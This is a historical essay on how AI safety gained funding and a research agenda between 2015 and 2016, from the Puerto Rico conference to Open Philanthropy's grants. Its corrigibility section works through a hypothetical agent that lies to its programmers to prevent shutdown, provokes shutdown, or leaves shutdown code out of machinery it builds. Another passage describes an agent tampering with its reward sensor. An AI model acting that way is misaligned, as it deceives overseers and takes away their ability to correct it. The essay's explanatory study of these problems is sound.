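The first large sum of money for AI safety research came out of a conference held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, whose president was the physicist Max Tegmark, hosted about 80 people. Jaan Tallinn, who helped found Skype and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, paid for the event, according to CSER (2015).

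The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists all three founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, on the organising committee. Russell, Peter Norvig of Google, and Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009, were also members. Such a committee would have been hard to imagine when audiences were shouting at Omohundro. Musk and Bostrom spoke in the session on the intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky and DeepMind's Shane Legg were on its panel. To encourage candour, the organisers barred journalists and did not allow anyone to share a speaker's remarks without permission.

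Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, who attended the conference as graduate students, later co-wrote *Concrete Problems*. So at least two of its six authors were part of this movement 17 months before the paper appeared.

Conn writes that Musk announced his $10 million gift at the end of the conference. The institute published its open letter on 11 January with the signatures of over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The gift was announced publicly on 15 January.

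### What the signatures show

The letter, which the institute keeps online as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommends research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial" and says that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It mentions "potential pitfalls" but not superintelligence, loss of control or extinction. Someone who rejected the argument of Bostrom's book could still sign the letter sincerely, because almost everyone wants AI systems to do what we want.

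The letter's web page now lists 11,251 signatures, but they are almost worthless as evidence that AI researchers believed in AI risk, because the text is vague and sceptics signed it too. Hinton, LeCun and Etzioni are all on the list, and so is Bengio, despite the critical article he sent to his Montreal group.

The signatures are better evidence about the field's standing. Leading researchers signed a request for safety research alongside Yudkowsky and Bostrom, which few would have done if the association had seemed likely to damage their reputations. But they gave this standing to a very broad subject that included self-driving cars and software verification. A signatory could support work on those while still regarding work on superintelligence as eccentric.

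The letter also had an effect that AAAI's similar recommendation in 2009 did not, because Elon Musk was ready to act on it with his own money. Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, quotes his stated reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". The institute's press release, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), likewise attributes his donation to the "widespread agreement". This can't be the whole explanation, because Musk had been calling AI a demon three months earlier and was already an adviser to CSER. He was already inclined to spend the money, and the signatures probably gave him an occasion and a respectable recipient.

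### Three hundred applications

Applications opened on 22 January (Galef, 2015, *January 2015 Newsletter*) and closed on 1 March. Tegmark (2015) reported in *AI grant results* that the institute received about 300 applications, requesting about $100 million in total. Reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter of applicants to submit full proposals by 17 May, and on 1 July the institute named 37 winning teams, about one applicant in eight. The institute had planned to give away $6 million in this round, but the winners shared about $7 million, including $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy. The average award was around $190,000, compared with an average request of around $330,000.

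Teams requested $100 million in under six weeks, which suggests that a shortage of money had been holding some research back. The requests don't show that 300 teams already wanted to work on AI safety, because first-round applications needed only 300 to 1,000 words and academics are good at describing their existing work in a new funder's terms.

Open Philanthropy was then a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and its staff followed the competition closely. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) is useful because it includes their complaints about an organisation they were funding. They thought the proposals were strong overall, especially given the unusual topic and short notice, but found "significantly fewer very strong proposals" than the institute's poll of its reviewers had led them to expect. Some applicants told them it wasn't clear what kinds of research were eligible.

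Deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners, and the staff suspected that small budgets were part of the reason. The institute had told finalists that requests below $100,000 stood a better chance, and some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew between rounds. The money therefore reached relatively few of the people whose systems had made AI look much more powerful. This may reflect the terms of the competition more than deep-learning researchers' interest in safety, since $100,000 is an unattractive sum for a long application.

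Dario Amodei, Open Philanthropy's technical adviser, helped it read the first-round applications. A year before he published his own list of problems, he had seen what researchers proposed when offered funding for safety work.

### Was there an agenda to work on?

The problems-first explanation depends on the claim that researchers had no usable agenda before June 2016. Two documents from the winter of 2014–15 count against that claim, at least in part.

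The open letter came with a longer document, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) published under the same title as the letter. Its short-term half ranges over unemployment, privacy, the law of driverless cars and autonomous weapons. For computer scientists, it divides the problem of making AI robust into four areas:

- Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements ("Did I build the system right?").
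- Validity means choosing requirements that produce the behaviour people want ("Did I build the right system?").
- Security means preventing outsiders from manipulating the system.
- Control means keeping the ability to correct the system once it is running ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?").

A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A system with such a proof can still go wrong if φ is false or ψ is a bad requirement. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that must clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. The requirement should have been to keep the floor clean. The reward that sent the virtual bicycle round in circles had the same flaw.

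The long-term half applies the four headings to systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Russell and colleagues justify this research by comparing it to home insurance, which is worth buying even though the house will probably not burn down. They suggest studying how a system's learned versions of human concepts might fail in radically new situations, and building simple systems that seek resources or resist disruption.

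A specialist in formal verification could have started work immediately, with established methods and a community of colleagues. A student who trained neural networks would have had more trouble, because the most relevant suggestions are only a sentence or two each and don't specify a system to train or a quantity to measure.

Russell's slides for the conference, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, are more specific. He proposed "provably beneficial" AI, then asked, "Yes, but how?" His answer was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches someone's behaviour and works out what reward function the person seems to be maximising. He also sketched a cooperative version, in which the machine would begin very unsure of what people want and would therefore explore cautiously. Russell had already published on inverse reinforcement learning with Andrew Ng in 2000.

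### MIRI's agenda

MIRI had published its own list on 23 December 2014 (*Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014). The agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), describes tractable topics as ones with "concrete open problems, where progress could be made immediately". Soares and Fallenstein considered program verification crucial but left it out because plenty of people were already working on it.

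Four of Soares and Fallenstein's six topics concern the foundations of reasoning. One example is a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A program that uses standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed and defects. Yet the copy will make the same move, so the only possible outcomes are that both cooperate or both defect. They wanted a general theory of what would happen if a program did something it will not in fact do.

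The other two topics are corrigibility, meaning an agent's willingness to accept correction, and value learning. Value learning is the closest to machine learning. If engineers train a system on scenes of happy people labeled "good", it might learn that the goal is human-shaped objects with happy expressions, and build mechanical dolls. Soares and Fallenstein asked how a system could notice ambiguities in its training examples and ask its operators about them.

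*MIRI's technical research agenda* defended its emphasis on theory with an analogy from chess. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly by searching the tree of all possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but it would be hard to design a trustworthy shortcut without knowing what the shortcut approximates. In the online discussion of the agenda, a reader objected that safety and capability would have to develop together, and that even a primitive prototype is "immensely valuable in thinking about safety". Later research supports the objection, since most of it has been done on working systems. In 2014, however, MIRI had no prototype of the kind of machine it was worried about.

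Mathematicians and logicians had a workable agenda in 2015, and verification researchers had something close to one, so the claim that none existed is false. It is much more plausible if restricted to people who train neural networks. MIRI seems to have seen this gap, and in July 2016 it announced a second agenda, on machine-learning systems, to run alongside the first.

### How to build an off switch

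The corrigibility problem shows what work on MIRI's agenda involved. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, presented it at a workshop in Austin, Texas, three weeks after the Puerto Rico conference. They imagined an agent with a shutdown button and asked for a utility function that meets five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if the programmers press the button.
2. It has no incentive to stop them from pressing it.
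3. It has no incentive to make them press it.
4. Any new agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Ordinary software meets the first requirement trivially, but an agent capable enough to consider disabling the button or deceiving the people who control it may not. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent with no reason to resist. They rejected the obvious remedy of adding penalties for deception, because the agent would still benefit from finding a form of deception that the penalties didn't cover. They compared this remedy to fixing a toaster design that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

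In their model, the agent acts once, sees whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its normal work is worth 10 units of utility and shutting down on command is worth 2. If it leaves the programmers alone, there is a 50 per cent chance that they will press the button. By giving up 1 unit of normal work, it can reassure them with a lie, which cuts the chance to 10 per cent, or frighten them, which raises it to 90 per cent. Leaving them alone has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. Lying has an expected value of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3, so the agent lies.

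| Value of shutting down on command | Leave the programmers alone | Lie to prevent a press | Frighten them into a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | **8.3** | 2.7 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | **18.9** |
| 10 | **10.0** | 9.1 | 9.9 |

The agent protects itself if shutdown is worth too little, and tries to provoke a shutdown, perhaps by doing something harmful on purpose, if it is worth too much. When shutdown and normal work are both worth 10, the agent has nothing to gain either way. But if it wins the lottery and can suddenly achieve far more, a fixed shutdown value of 10 is too low, and the agent has a reason to protect itself again.

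The compensation therefore has to change with the agent's prospects. This idea, utility indifference, goes back to Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, who imagined someone guarding an AI with a finger on a detonator. For each first action the agent might take, let N be the normal utility it can expect if nobody presses the button, and S the shutdown utility it can expect if somebody does. The designers add a correction f = N − S to the shutdown utility. A press is then worth

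S + f = S + (N − S) = N,

exactly as much as no press. If p is the probability of a press, the action's total expected value is (1 − p)N + pN = N. The probability has dropped out, so the agent won't pay anything to change it. It also shuts down when told to. By then its first action has fixed f, and only the shutdown utility is left to maximise.

This works for the button but fails the fourth requirement. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site, and leaving out the code that obeys shutdown commands would save a little effort. With invented numbers, N rises from 100 to 101. S falls from 0 to −1,000, because a shutdown would now leave the machines running. The correction rises from 100 to 1,101, and the value of a press becomes −1,000 + 1,101 = 101. The correction cancels the harm from the runaway machinery, however large, so the agent gains one unit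 even if someone presses the button, and it leaves the code out.

In the second failure, the agent arranges for its own button to be pressed. Suppose it gets 10 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, N is 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so N is 10, and the agent builds the arm. The arm doesn't affect the coin, but the agent values every action as though nobody will press the button, so it values a press after tails as if it had prevented tails. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit itself to doing damage whenever things went badly, so that people would press the button.

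Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical outcomes might fix the coin problem. The machinery problem looked harder to them because it comes from the compensation itself. They also didn't know how to define shutdown, since an agent constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it stopped all its machines at once. They left the problem "wide-open".

It is still under discussion. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five requirements across a broad class of environments, and instead proposes several rewards in a strict order of priority. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a way to alter a goal so that it meets every requirement except the fourth, with an extension for that one. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the third requirement, on the grounds that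 an agent should perhaps encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

This was a tractable problem in January 2015. Anyone who knew some probability theory could check the proofs, look for a better utility function or find another flaw in the existing one. But the problem concerned an imaginary agent that plans perfectly, and there was no real system to train.

### What the money paid for

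If attention and money could create a field without a machine-learning agenda, the effect should be visible in the 37 grants. The sample below comes mainly from the project summaries in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. Sorting the projects requires judgement, because applicants have reasons to make old work sound new.

| Project | Old or new | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
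| MIRI's models of corrigible agents | Continued | The proposal promised to "improve our toy models" |
| AI Impacts, on when human-level AI might arrive | Continued | Its staff were already comparing the brain with supercomputers |
| Russell's work on learning human values | Continued | He had worked on inverse reinforcement learning since the late 1990s |
| Heather Roff's study of human control over weapons | Continued | She had published on autonomous weapons in 2013 and 2014 |
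| Tom Dietterich's work on AI systems in unforeseen situations | Partly new | He said the grant would "launch" it, but it drew on methods for detecting anomalies |
| Programs that reason about modifying themselves | New | Earlier solutions existed only as pen-and-paper proofs |
| Workshops at the Hastings Center | New | The grant paid for meetings between separate disciplines |
| A joint Oxford–Cambridge research centre | New | The grant created it |

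The joint centre was the clearest addition. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* puts its share at $1.5 million, about a fifth of the total. According to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), the grant would let Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute become the world's largest institute working on smarter-than-human machines.

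Much of the technical money in this sample went to people with existing lines of research, and the new items were mostly institutions and meetings. GiveWell's staff thought it fairly likely that some of the winners would have found funding elsewhere, but doubted that most would have. The grants therefore increased the amount of safety research, but they seem to have done less to give machine-learning researchers new experiments to run, as one would expect if the money came before a suitable research agenda.

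The grants also gave AI safety some standing. Dietterich was president of AAAI, and another winner, Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University, was a past president. AI researchers would find it harder to dismiss the subject as science fiction when the head of their professional association had a grant to study it. But Dietterich and Veloso were eminent in AI generally, and their example probably carried less weight in deep-learning groups like Krueger's.

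### OpenAI

On 11 December, OpenAI (2015) announced itself as a non-profit research company co-chaired by Musk and Sam Altman. Its backers had committed $1 billion, the largest sum of the year, though the company expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. Its research director, Ilya Sutskever, had attended the Puerto Rico conference and signed the open letter. Bengio became an adviser.

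The announcement began with deep learning's surprisingly good results on images, speech and translation. It said that AI might eventually match people at virtually every intellectual task, and that it was hard to imagine how much such a system could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". Nobody could predict when AI would reach that level, so the founders wanted there to be, by then, a leading laboratory that would put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest".

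These reasons combine the attention-first explanation with the common cause. The founders were responding to rapid progress and to a danger that Musk and Altman had read about in Bostrom, not to a technical result about safety. But they were starting a company to build AI, and most of the money was never meant for safety research. Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) reprinted the original text, in which they wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same wording that week. The version now on OpenAI's website ends at "as possible", without "safely".

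The founders did not name any safety problems that their researchers would work on. One of those researchers, John Schulman, helped write *Concrete Problems* six months later.

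## 2012 to 2017: why the largest funder changed its mind

Open Philanthropy's move into AI safety is the best-documented decision in this history, because the foundation published long explanations of what it did. It grew out of GiveWell to help Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna give away their fortune. Its director, Holden Karnofsky, wrote a detailed case against MIRI in 2012, but in 2016 he was putting more senior staff time into AI risk than into any other cause.

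### An argument from silence

Karnofsky writes in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that he first heard about AI risk in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, from people who later became part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good and act on them. He found the subject fascinating. He accepted that very powerful AI was possible and would not necessarily share human values, but he still doubted that MIRI deserved money.

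Karnofsky's technical objection was that MIRI seemed to assume advanced AI would be an agent, which chooses actions and carries them out. He thought it might be a tool, which works out an answer and leaves the decision to a person. For example, a navigation program that displays routes is a tool, while a self-driving car is an agent. Much of MIRI's argument concerned machines that act to protect their goals, so it would not apply to tools. None of the MIRI supporters he asked could give him a good reason to expect agents, and friends in technical fields often found the idea of a tool natural.

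His main objection was that he could find almost no endorsements of MIRI's ideas from people with relevant expertise, and he felt unqualified to judge the ideas himself. He reasoned that an important subject normally has experts, and that these experts probably had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to state. His best guess at the counterargument was the difference between tools and agents. MIRI's staff added to his doubts by seeming to think they might build general AI themselves, well ahead of everyone else. So did the many supporters who told him that even a minute chance of success would make MIRI the best charity in the world, an argument that MIRI itself rejected.

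Deferring to experts works well on most subjects, but it fails when the experts have never looked at the question. Someone who can't follow the physics of a perpetual-motion machine is right not to invest if no physicist will, because physicists have studied whether such machines can work. Krueger found in Montreal a year later that the experts there had not looked at the question.

### What changed his mind

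Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on machine learning. They gave him the impression that their colleagues were uninterested in AI risk, or afraid of looking unserious, but had no particular reasons to dismiss it. GiveWell began a brief investigation in January 2014. By June he guessed that researchers were inactive "despite a reasonable possibility that action would be helpful now".

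The biggest change came with *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky had skimmed Bostrom's book before its release and thought its message very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead, public figures praised it and Stuart Russell agreed there was a real problem. The published criticisms did not persuade Karnofsky, and he saw no researcher use his argument about tools. Friends in the field told him many of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

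So the book changed his mind, though he learned no new argument from it. It gave the experts a reason to present any refutation they had, and as far as he could tell, they had none.

Some invented numbers show how much such evidence can be worth. Suppose he had been 80 per cent sure that strong counterarguments existed. If they did, a famous book would probably draw them out, so say there was a 10 per cent chance that he would still see none. If they didn't exist, say the chance was 90 per cent. Seeing none should have lowered his confidence to

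(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the 10 per cent. If busy experts with good counterarguments would have kept quiet half the time despite the publicity, the answer is 0.40 / 0.58, or about 69 per cent, and he should have changed his mind only a little.

The Puerto Rico conference helped with this difficulty because it brought leading researchers together with the people they disagreed with. Karnofsky had paused the investigation to wait for it. The open letter was worded too broadly for him to treat it as support for Bostrom, but reports from attendees convinced him that his guess about hidden counterarguments was wrong. The conference probably mattered a good deal, because Bostrom's book had not yet made AI a priority. In late October 2014, Karnofsky's *Update on Open Philanthropy Project* (2014) still listed biosecurity and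 geoengineering as the leading candidates among global catastrophic risks.

While Bostrom's book was weakening Karnofsky's argument from silence, progress in deep learning was weakening his favourite technical objection. As he learned about deep learning and reinforcement learning, he came to think that agents might be easier to build than tools, because reinforcement learning trains a system to act. He had also guessed that people would be able to inspect an AI system's reasoning, but neural networks made that look extremely hard.

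Karnofsky had been impressed by experts' silence on AI risk. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he concluded that there were no such experts, because no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the subject.

He then worried that the book, the letter and Musk's $10 million might have convinced other donors at the same time as him. Open Philanthropy looked for causes that others neglected, so publicity was partly a reason to stay away. During 2015 his staff examined the Future of Life Institute's grant competition and hired Daniel Dewey, a researcher who had worked at Bostrom's institute, to survey the field. They decided that it still needed money.

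### The "biggest reservation"

In May 2016 Karnofsky argued for the new priority in a post for GiveWell's Open Philanthropy project. He judged causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. He wrote that he had long thought AI risk was important and neglected, but that his "biggest reservation" had been tractability. His concern was that powerful AI might use methods so different from current ones that any technical work done in 2016 would be irrelevant.

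Two things had reduced this reservation. He now saw at least a 10 per cent chance of what he called transformative AI within 20 years, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. If it came that soon, it would more probably resemble existing systems. And conversations about open technical problems had persuaded him that there was a substantial amount of work worth doing, however long transformative AI took. The problems he named were:

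- teaching systems what people value, for example by inverse reinforcement learning
- designing reinforcement learning systems that won't seize control of their rewards, have unreasonably far-reaching effects, or exploit differences between the stated reward and the designers' intention
- making machine learning easier to understand, and able to cope with large changes in its inputs or at least detect them
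- formally specifying and verifying deep-learning and other AI systems
- working out in theory what properties a powerful system should have
- several questions arising from a series of blog posts by Paul Christiano.

Karnofsky explained one of them, a form of reward hacking like that of Omohundro's chess robot, for non-technical readers. A capable system with access to the real world could tamper with the sensor that reports its reward. It might discover how to do this only after gathering a lot of real-world data, and so pass every earlier test. He described the problem as an engineering task, which was to design a form of reinforcement learning that pursues a goal in the world while observing it only indirectly.

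He expected research on these problems to help even if the solutions proved useless, because it would build a community able to deal with later risks. He thought building that community would be difficult "in the absence of concrete technical challenges". This strongly supports the problems-first explanation, since the field's future main funder thought people needed workable problems to gather around. It also shows that he valued the problems partly as a way to recruit people.

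He still saw "real questions" about whether there was useful work to do, and few grants he could make quickly. He decided that the stakes and the lack of other funders justified funding work with what he called "reasonable tractability".

### Twenty-five conversations

Before publishing the post, Open Philanthropy's staff tried to find out whether AI researchers outside their circle would object. They requested 35 conversations, looking especially for sceptics, and had held 25 by publication. About three-quarters of these were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories, and the rest with students and junior researchers.

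They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. Most of the researchers hadn't spent much time on AI risk, but those with opinions mostly supported the foundation's aims. Karnofsky said the conversations made him slightly more positive.

"Slightly" was about right, because a few well-known researchers whom the staff suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk, and their conversations would have been the most likely to go badly. The interviewers also had a very large sum to give away, and researchers seldom tell a potential donor that the donor's interests are silly. Still, the conversations do suggest that outright hostility was less common in private than Krueger's experience or Ng's remark about Mars implies.

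### The advisers who wrote the agenda

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out on 21 June 2016, more than six weeks after Karnofsky first announced that AI would be a major priority. On 24 June he added a link to the paper beneath his sentence about technical challenges. The published paper can't have caused the decision, but its ideas could have, because several of its authors were advising him.

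They took up that role at different times:

- Dario Amodei was an adviser by January 2014, but on biology. GiveWell's *Exploring life sciences funding* (2014) describes him as a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford's medical school, a longtime supporter and Karnofsky's housemate. He began as an informal scientific adviser, and GiveWell had recently started to pay him.
- Jacob Steinhardt joined Karnofsky and Amodei at a meeting with MIRI in 2013. He had no advisory title in the notice of a conversation on machine learning that Open Philanthropy (2015) held on 21 March, but he was a "Science Advisor" in the notice of another that Open Philanthropy (2015) held on 19 August. He may have started earlier, since Karnofsky already had a small team of junior scientific advisers in October 2014.
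- Chris Olah took part in the March 2015 conversation, also without a title. Karnofsky named him as a technical adviser on 6 May 2016.
- Paul Christiano first appears as an adviser in the foundation's account of a grant it awarded in August 2016, for which he had reviewed research.

So at least three of the paper's six authors were advisers before it came out. Christiano may have been a fourth, and his ideas were already on Karnofsky's list in May.

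An early version of the agenda had appeared on the foundation's website about a year before the paper. In its 2015 report on AI risk, GiveWell listed five research areas that Amodei and Steinhardt had highlighted. The goals were systems that learn values instead of having them written in by hand, know when their predictions are unreliable, make decisions people can understand, keep working when the context changes, and have better user interfaces. The staff also treated attention and money as evidence of tractability, citing the signatures on the open letter and the applications for the Future of Life Institute's grants.

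The same few people also influenced Karnofsky's other reason for optimism. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that his 20-year estimate drew on work by Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt, later joined by three other young researchers. They had been listing kinds of reasoning that humans could do and AI could not. It was not clear that the list was very long, or that any item on it would need decades of trial and error. Taken together, the researchers' personal estimates pointed to at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

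Karnofsky acknowledged that the three advisers were "close friends", junior, and not a representative sample. He still preferred their detailed discussions to surveys in which experts answered without much thought. His two reasons for thinking the work tractable were less independent than they look, because both relied on the judgement of the same small group.

They based their judgement on progress in deep learning. Karnofsky cited a standard image-recognition contest in which the best error rate had fallen from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 3.6 per cent in 2015, compared with 5.1 per cent for a trained human. He also said that without the 20-year estimate, AI risk would probably still have been one of the foundation's causes, but with a lower priority. By his own account, then, technical progress mainly affected how much he did about AI risk.

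People around the foundation also influenced the paper, which thanks Karnofsky, Dewey and their colleague Nick Beckstead for helpful discussions. One of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants supported Christiano. The funding and the research agenda developed together among people who knew each other well, so it makes little sense to ask which produced the other in 2016. The order of the earlier steps is clearer. Bostrom's book and the conference made Karnofsky take the risk seriously by early 2015, and discussion of technical problems then helped persuade him that money could do something about it.

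### What the grants paid for

If tractability had decided where the money went, the largest sums should have gone to the most promising lines of research. They did not.

| Grant | Total | Per year | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2016 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Early work on the problem, and the chance that reviewers had underrated its research |
| Russell's Berkeley centre, 2016 | $5,555,550 over five years | $1.1 million | Establishing AI safety as an academic field |
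| OpenAI, 2017 | $30 million over three years | $10 million | Influence over a leading laboratory |
| MIRI, 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | $1.25 million | One outstanding researcher's praise |

#### MIRI

The foundation examined research more closely for its first MIRI grant than for any other. MIRI chose five of its best recent results for review. Four of them concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. For instance, it seems reasonable to give a 10 per cent chance that the trillionth digit of pi is a 7 before computing it, although the digit is already fixed.

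According to Open Philanthropy, two of its four technical advisers reviewed each of the four results MIRI had written up. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student wrote outside reviews, and Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The staff concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that its agenda had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other research they might fund. They compared the combined output to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

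The foundation therefore turned down a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. MIRI (2016) announced that even the smaller grant was the largest it had ever received. The foundation's staff said they made the grant because they weren't sure of their own assessment, MIRI had described the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, and it attracted technically able people to the subject. They also complained that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem.

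All four advisers had co-written *Concrete Problems*, which proposed a different kind of research, so they were not neutral. MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would be unimpressed without much longer discussions, whether or not its work was good. But Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, was the most optimistic of the four, so the disagreement wasn't simply between rival camps.

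The foundation renewed the grant a year later at two and a half times the annual rate. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) attributes this largely to a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for handling logical uncertainty, by a researcher whom the machine-learning community regarded as outstanding. Karnofsky had complained in 2012 that no impressive expert endorsed MIRI, and this review was such an endorsement. The foundation nevertheless remained sceptical of MIRI's research because of its advisers' views.

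#### The Berkeley centre

Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI planned to work on inverse reinforcement learning, inconsistent human preferences and values that are hard to define, such as health. Berkeley's researchers could publish on these problems, but Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for funding the centre had more to do with the field than with any of the problems. Its staff expected a centre to make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and build a career in it. They also hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would "solidify the place of this work" within AI and machine learning.

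Russell already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US defence research agency DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, but he would not have planned to announce a centre without substantial new money. The funder's staff gave a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of their advisers. An article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation as *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) put the funder's total giving on AI risk at about $7.5 million by October 2016, nearly three-quarters of which was the Berkeley grant.

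#### OpenAI

The OpenAI grant was four times that total. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy (2017) replied with a proposal for a partnership. Karnofsky would join the board, oversee safety and governance work with another director, and visit about once a week. Most of OpenAI's work at the time went into making AI more capable. The foundation's staff wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" the partnership, and that working closely with OpenAI was much more likely to have the impact they wanted than "supporting any particular line of research".

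They argued that if transformative AI came within 20 years, a leading laboratory would have far more influence than an organisation devoted only to reducing risk. They also hoped that safety work inside such a laboratory would make the subject more legitimate and offer researchers better careers. Tractability entered this reasoning only indirectly, through Karnofsky's plan to encourage alignment research "to the extent that there is promising work to be done".

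Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Christiano both worked at OpenAI, advised the foundation and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It had discussed the grant with its technical advisers, who included both men. Readers who know about these ties can give the decision less weight, but disclosure doesn't replace the independent judgement an outside panel might have given. Eight outside academics had reviewed MIRI, which had no comparable ties, for a grant one-sixtieth the size.

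### Did philanthropy build the field?

Critics think such arrangements explain much about AI safety. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues trace the field's ideas to effective altruism, to the study of threats to human survival, and to longtermism, the view that protecting the long-term future is a moral priority. They examine how the community spreads these ideas through web forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. A student might meet the ideas in a campus group or online and then build a career around them.

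Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, make a related criticism. *Studying People to Study AI* summarises their view that the field's ties to these movements encouraged uniform thinking and excluded outsiders. In her essay *Effective altruism is pushing a dangerous brand of AI safety*, Gebru writes, "Research priorities follow the funding." She mentions a workshop offering $100,000 in best-paper awards, a sum she had not seen in any academic discipline, and argues that the money draws attention away from people harmed by existing AI products.

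A scholarly chapter, *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, adds that donors in this area focus unusually heavily on technical problems and get little useful feedback, because the disasters they fear may lie in the future. It also notes a tension in promoting safety through laboratories that are trying to build highly capable AI. The OpenAI grant is a clear example of this.

Open Philanthropy's record supports part of this criticism. Karnofsky wrote that as his opinion of the effective altruism community improved, he became more inclined to believe that its arguments were carefully reasoned. His closest advisers on AI were friends he had met through GiveWell and that community. The foundation also set out to enlarge the field, which it thought worth doing even if the particular research it funded produced nothing useful.

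But much of the work predates the philanthropic funding. Weld and Etzioni wrote about safe software agents in 1994, and Russell had published on inverse reinforcement learning by 2000. MIRI was describing the alignment problem before Karnofsky had heard of it. Philanthropy can't have created those ideas, although it may well have determined which of them grew. Ahmed and colleagues' most striking example of a large infusion of money is the FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed in 2022, long after the events discussed here. Amodei and Olah were researchers at Google in mid-2016, so neither needed a philanthropist's grant to work on *Concrete Problems*.

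Karnofsky also raised the critics' main point himself. In a May 2016 post, he warned that he might be in an "echo chamber" in which his closest advisers and the effective altruism community reinforced each other's views. The search for sceptics and the outside reviews of MIRI were real attempts to correct for this, and the reviews went against MIRI even though the foundation considered MIRI's values close to its own. If loyalty to a shared ideology had decided the 2016 grants, MIRI should have received more, and Russell, a mainstream professor, should not have received eleven times as much as MIRI did.

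## 2016: five safety problems stated in machine-learning terms

Dario Amodei began writing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* partly to avoid another project, he recalled years later in a conversation among co-founders of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei thought people usually discussed AI safety in abstruse terms. He and Chris Olah, who sat at the next desk at Google and also went on to co-found Anthropic, wanted to tie it to the machine learning of the day. He remembered this as "almost a strange idea at the time".

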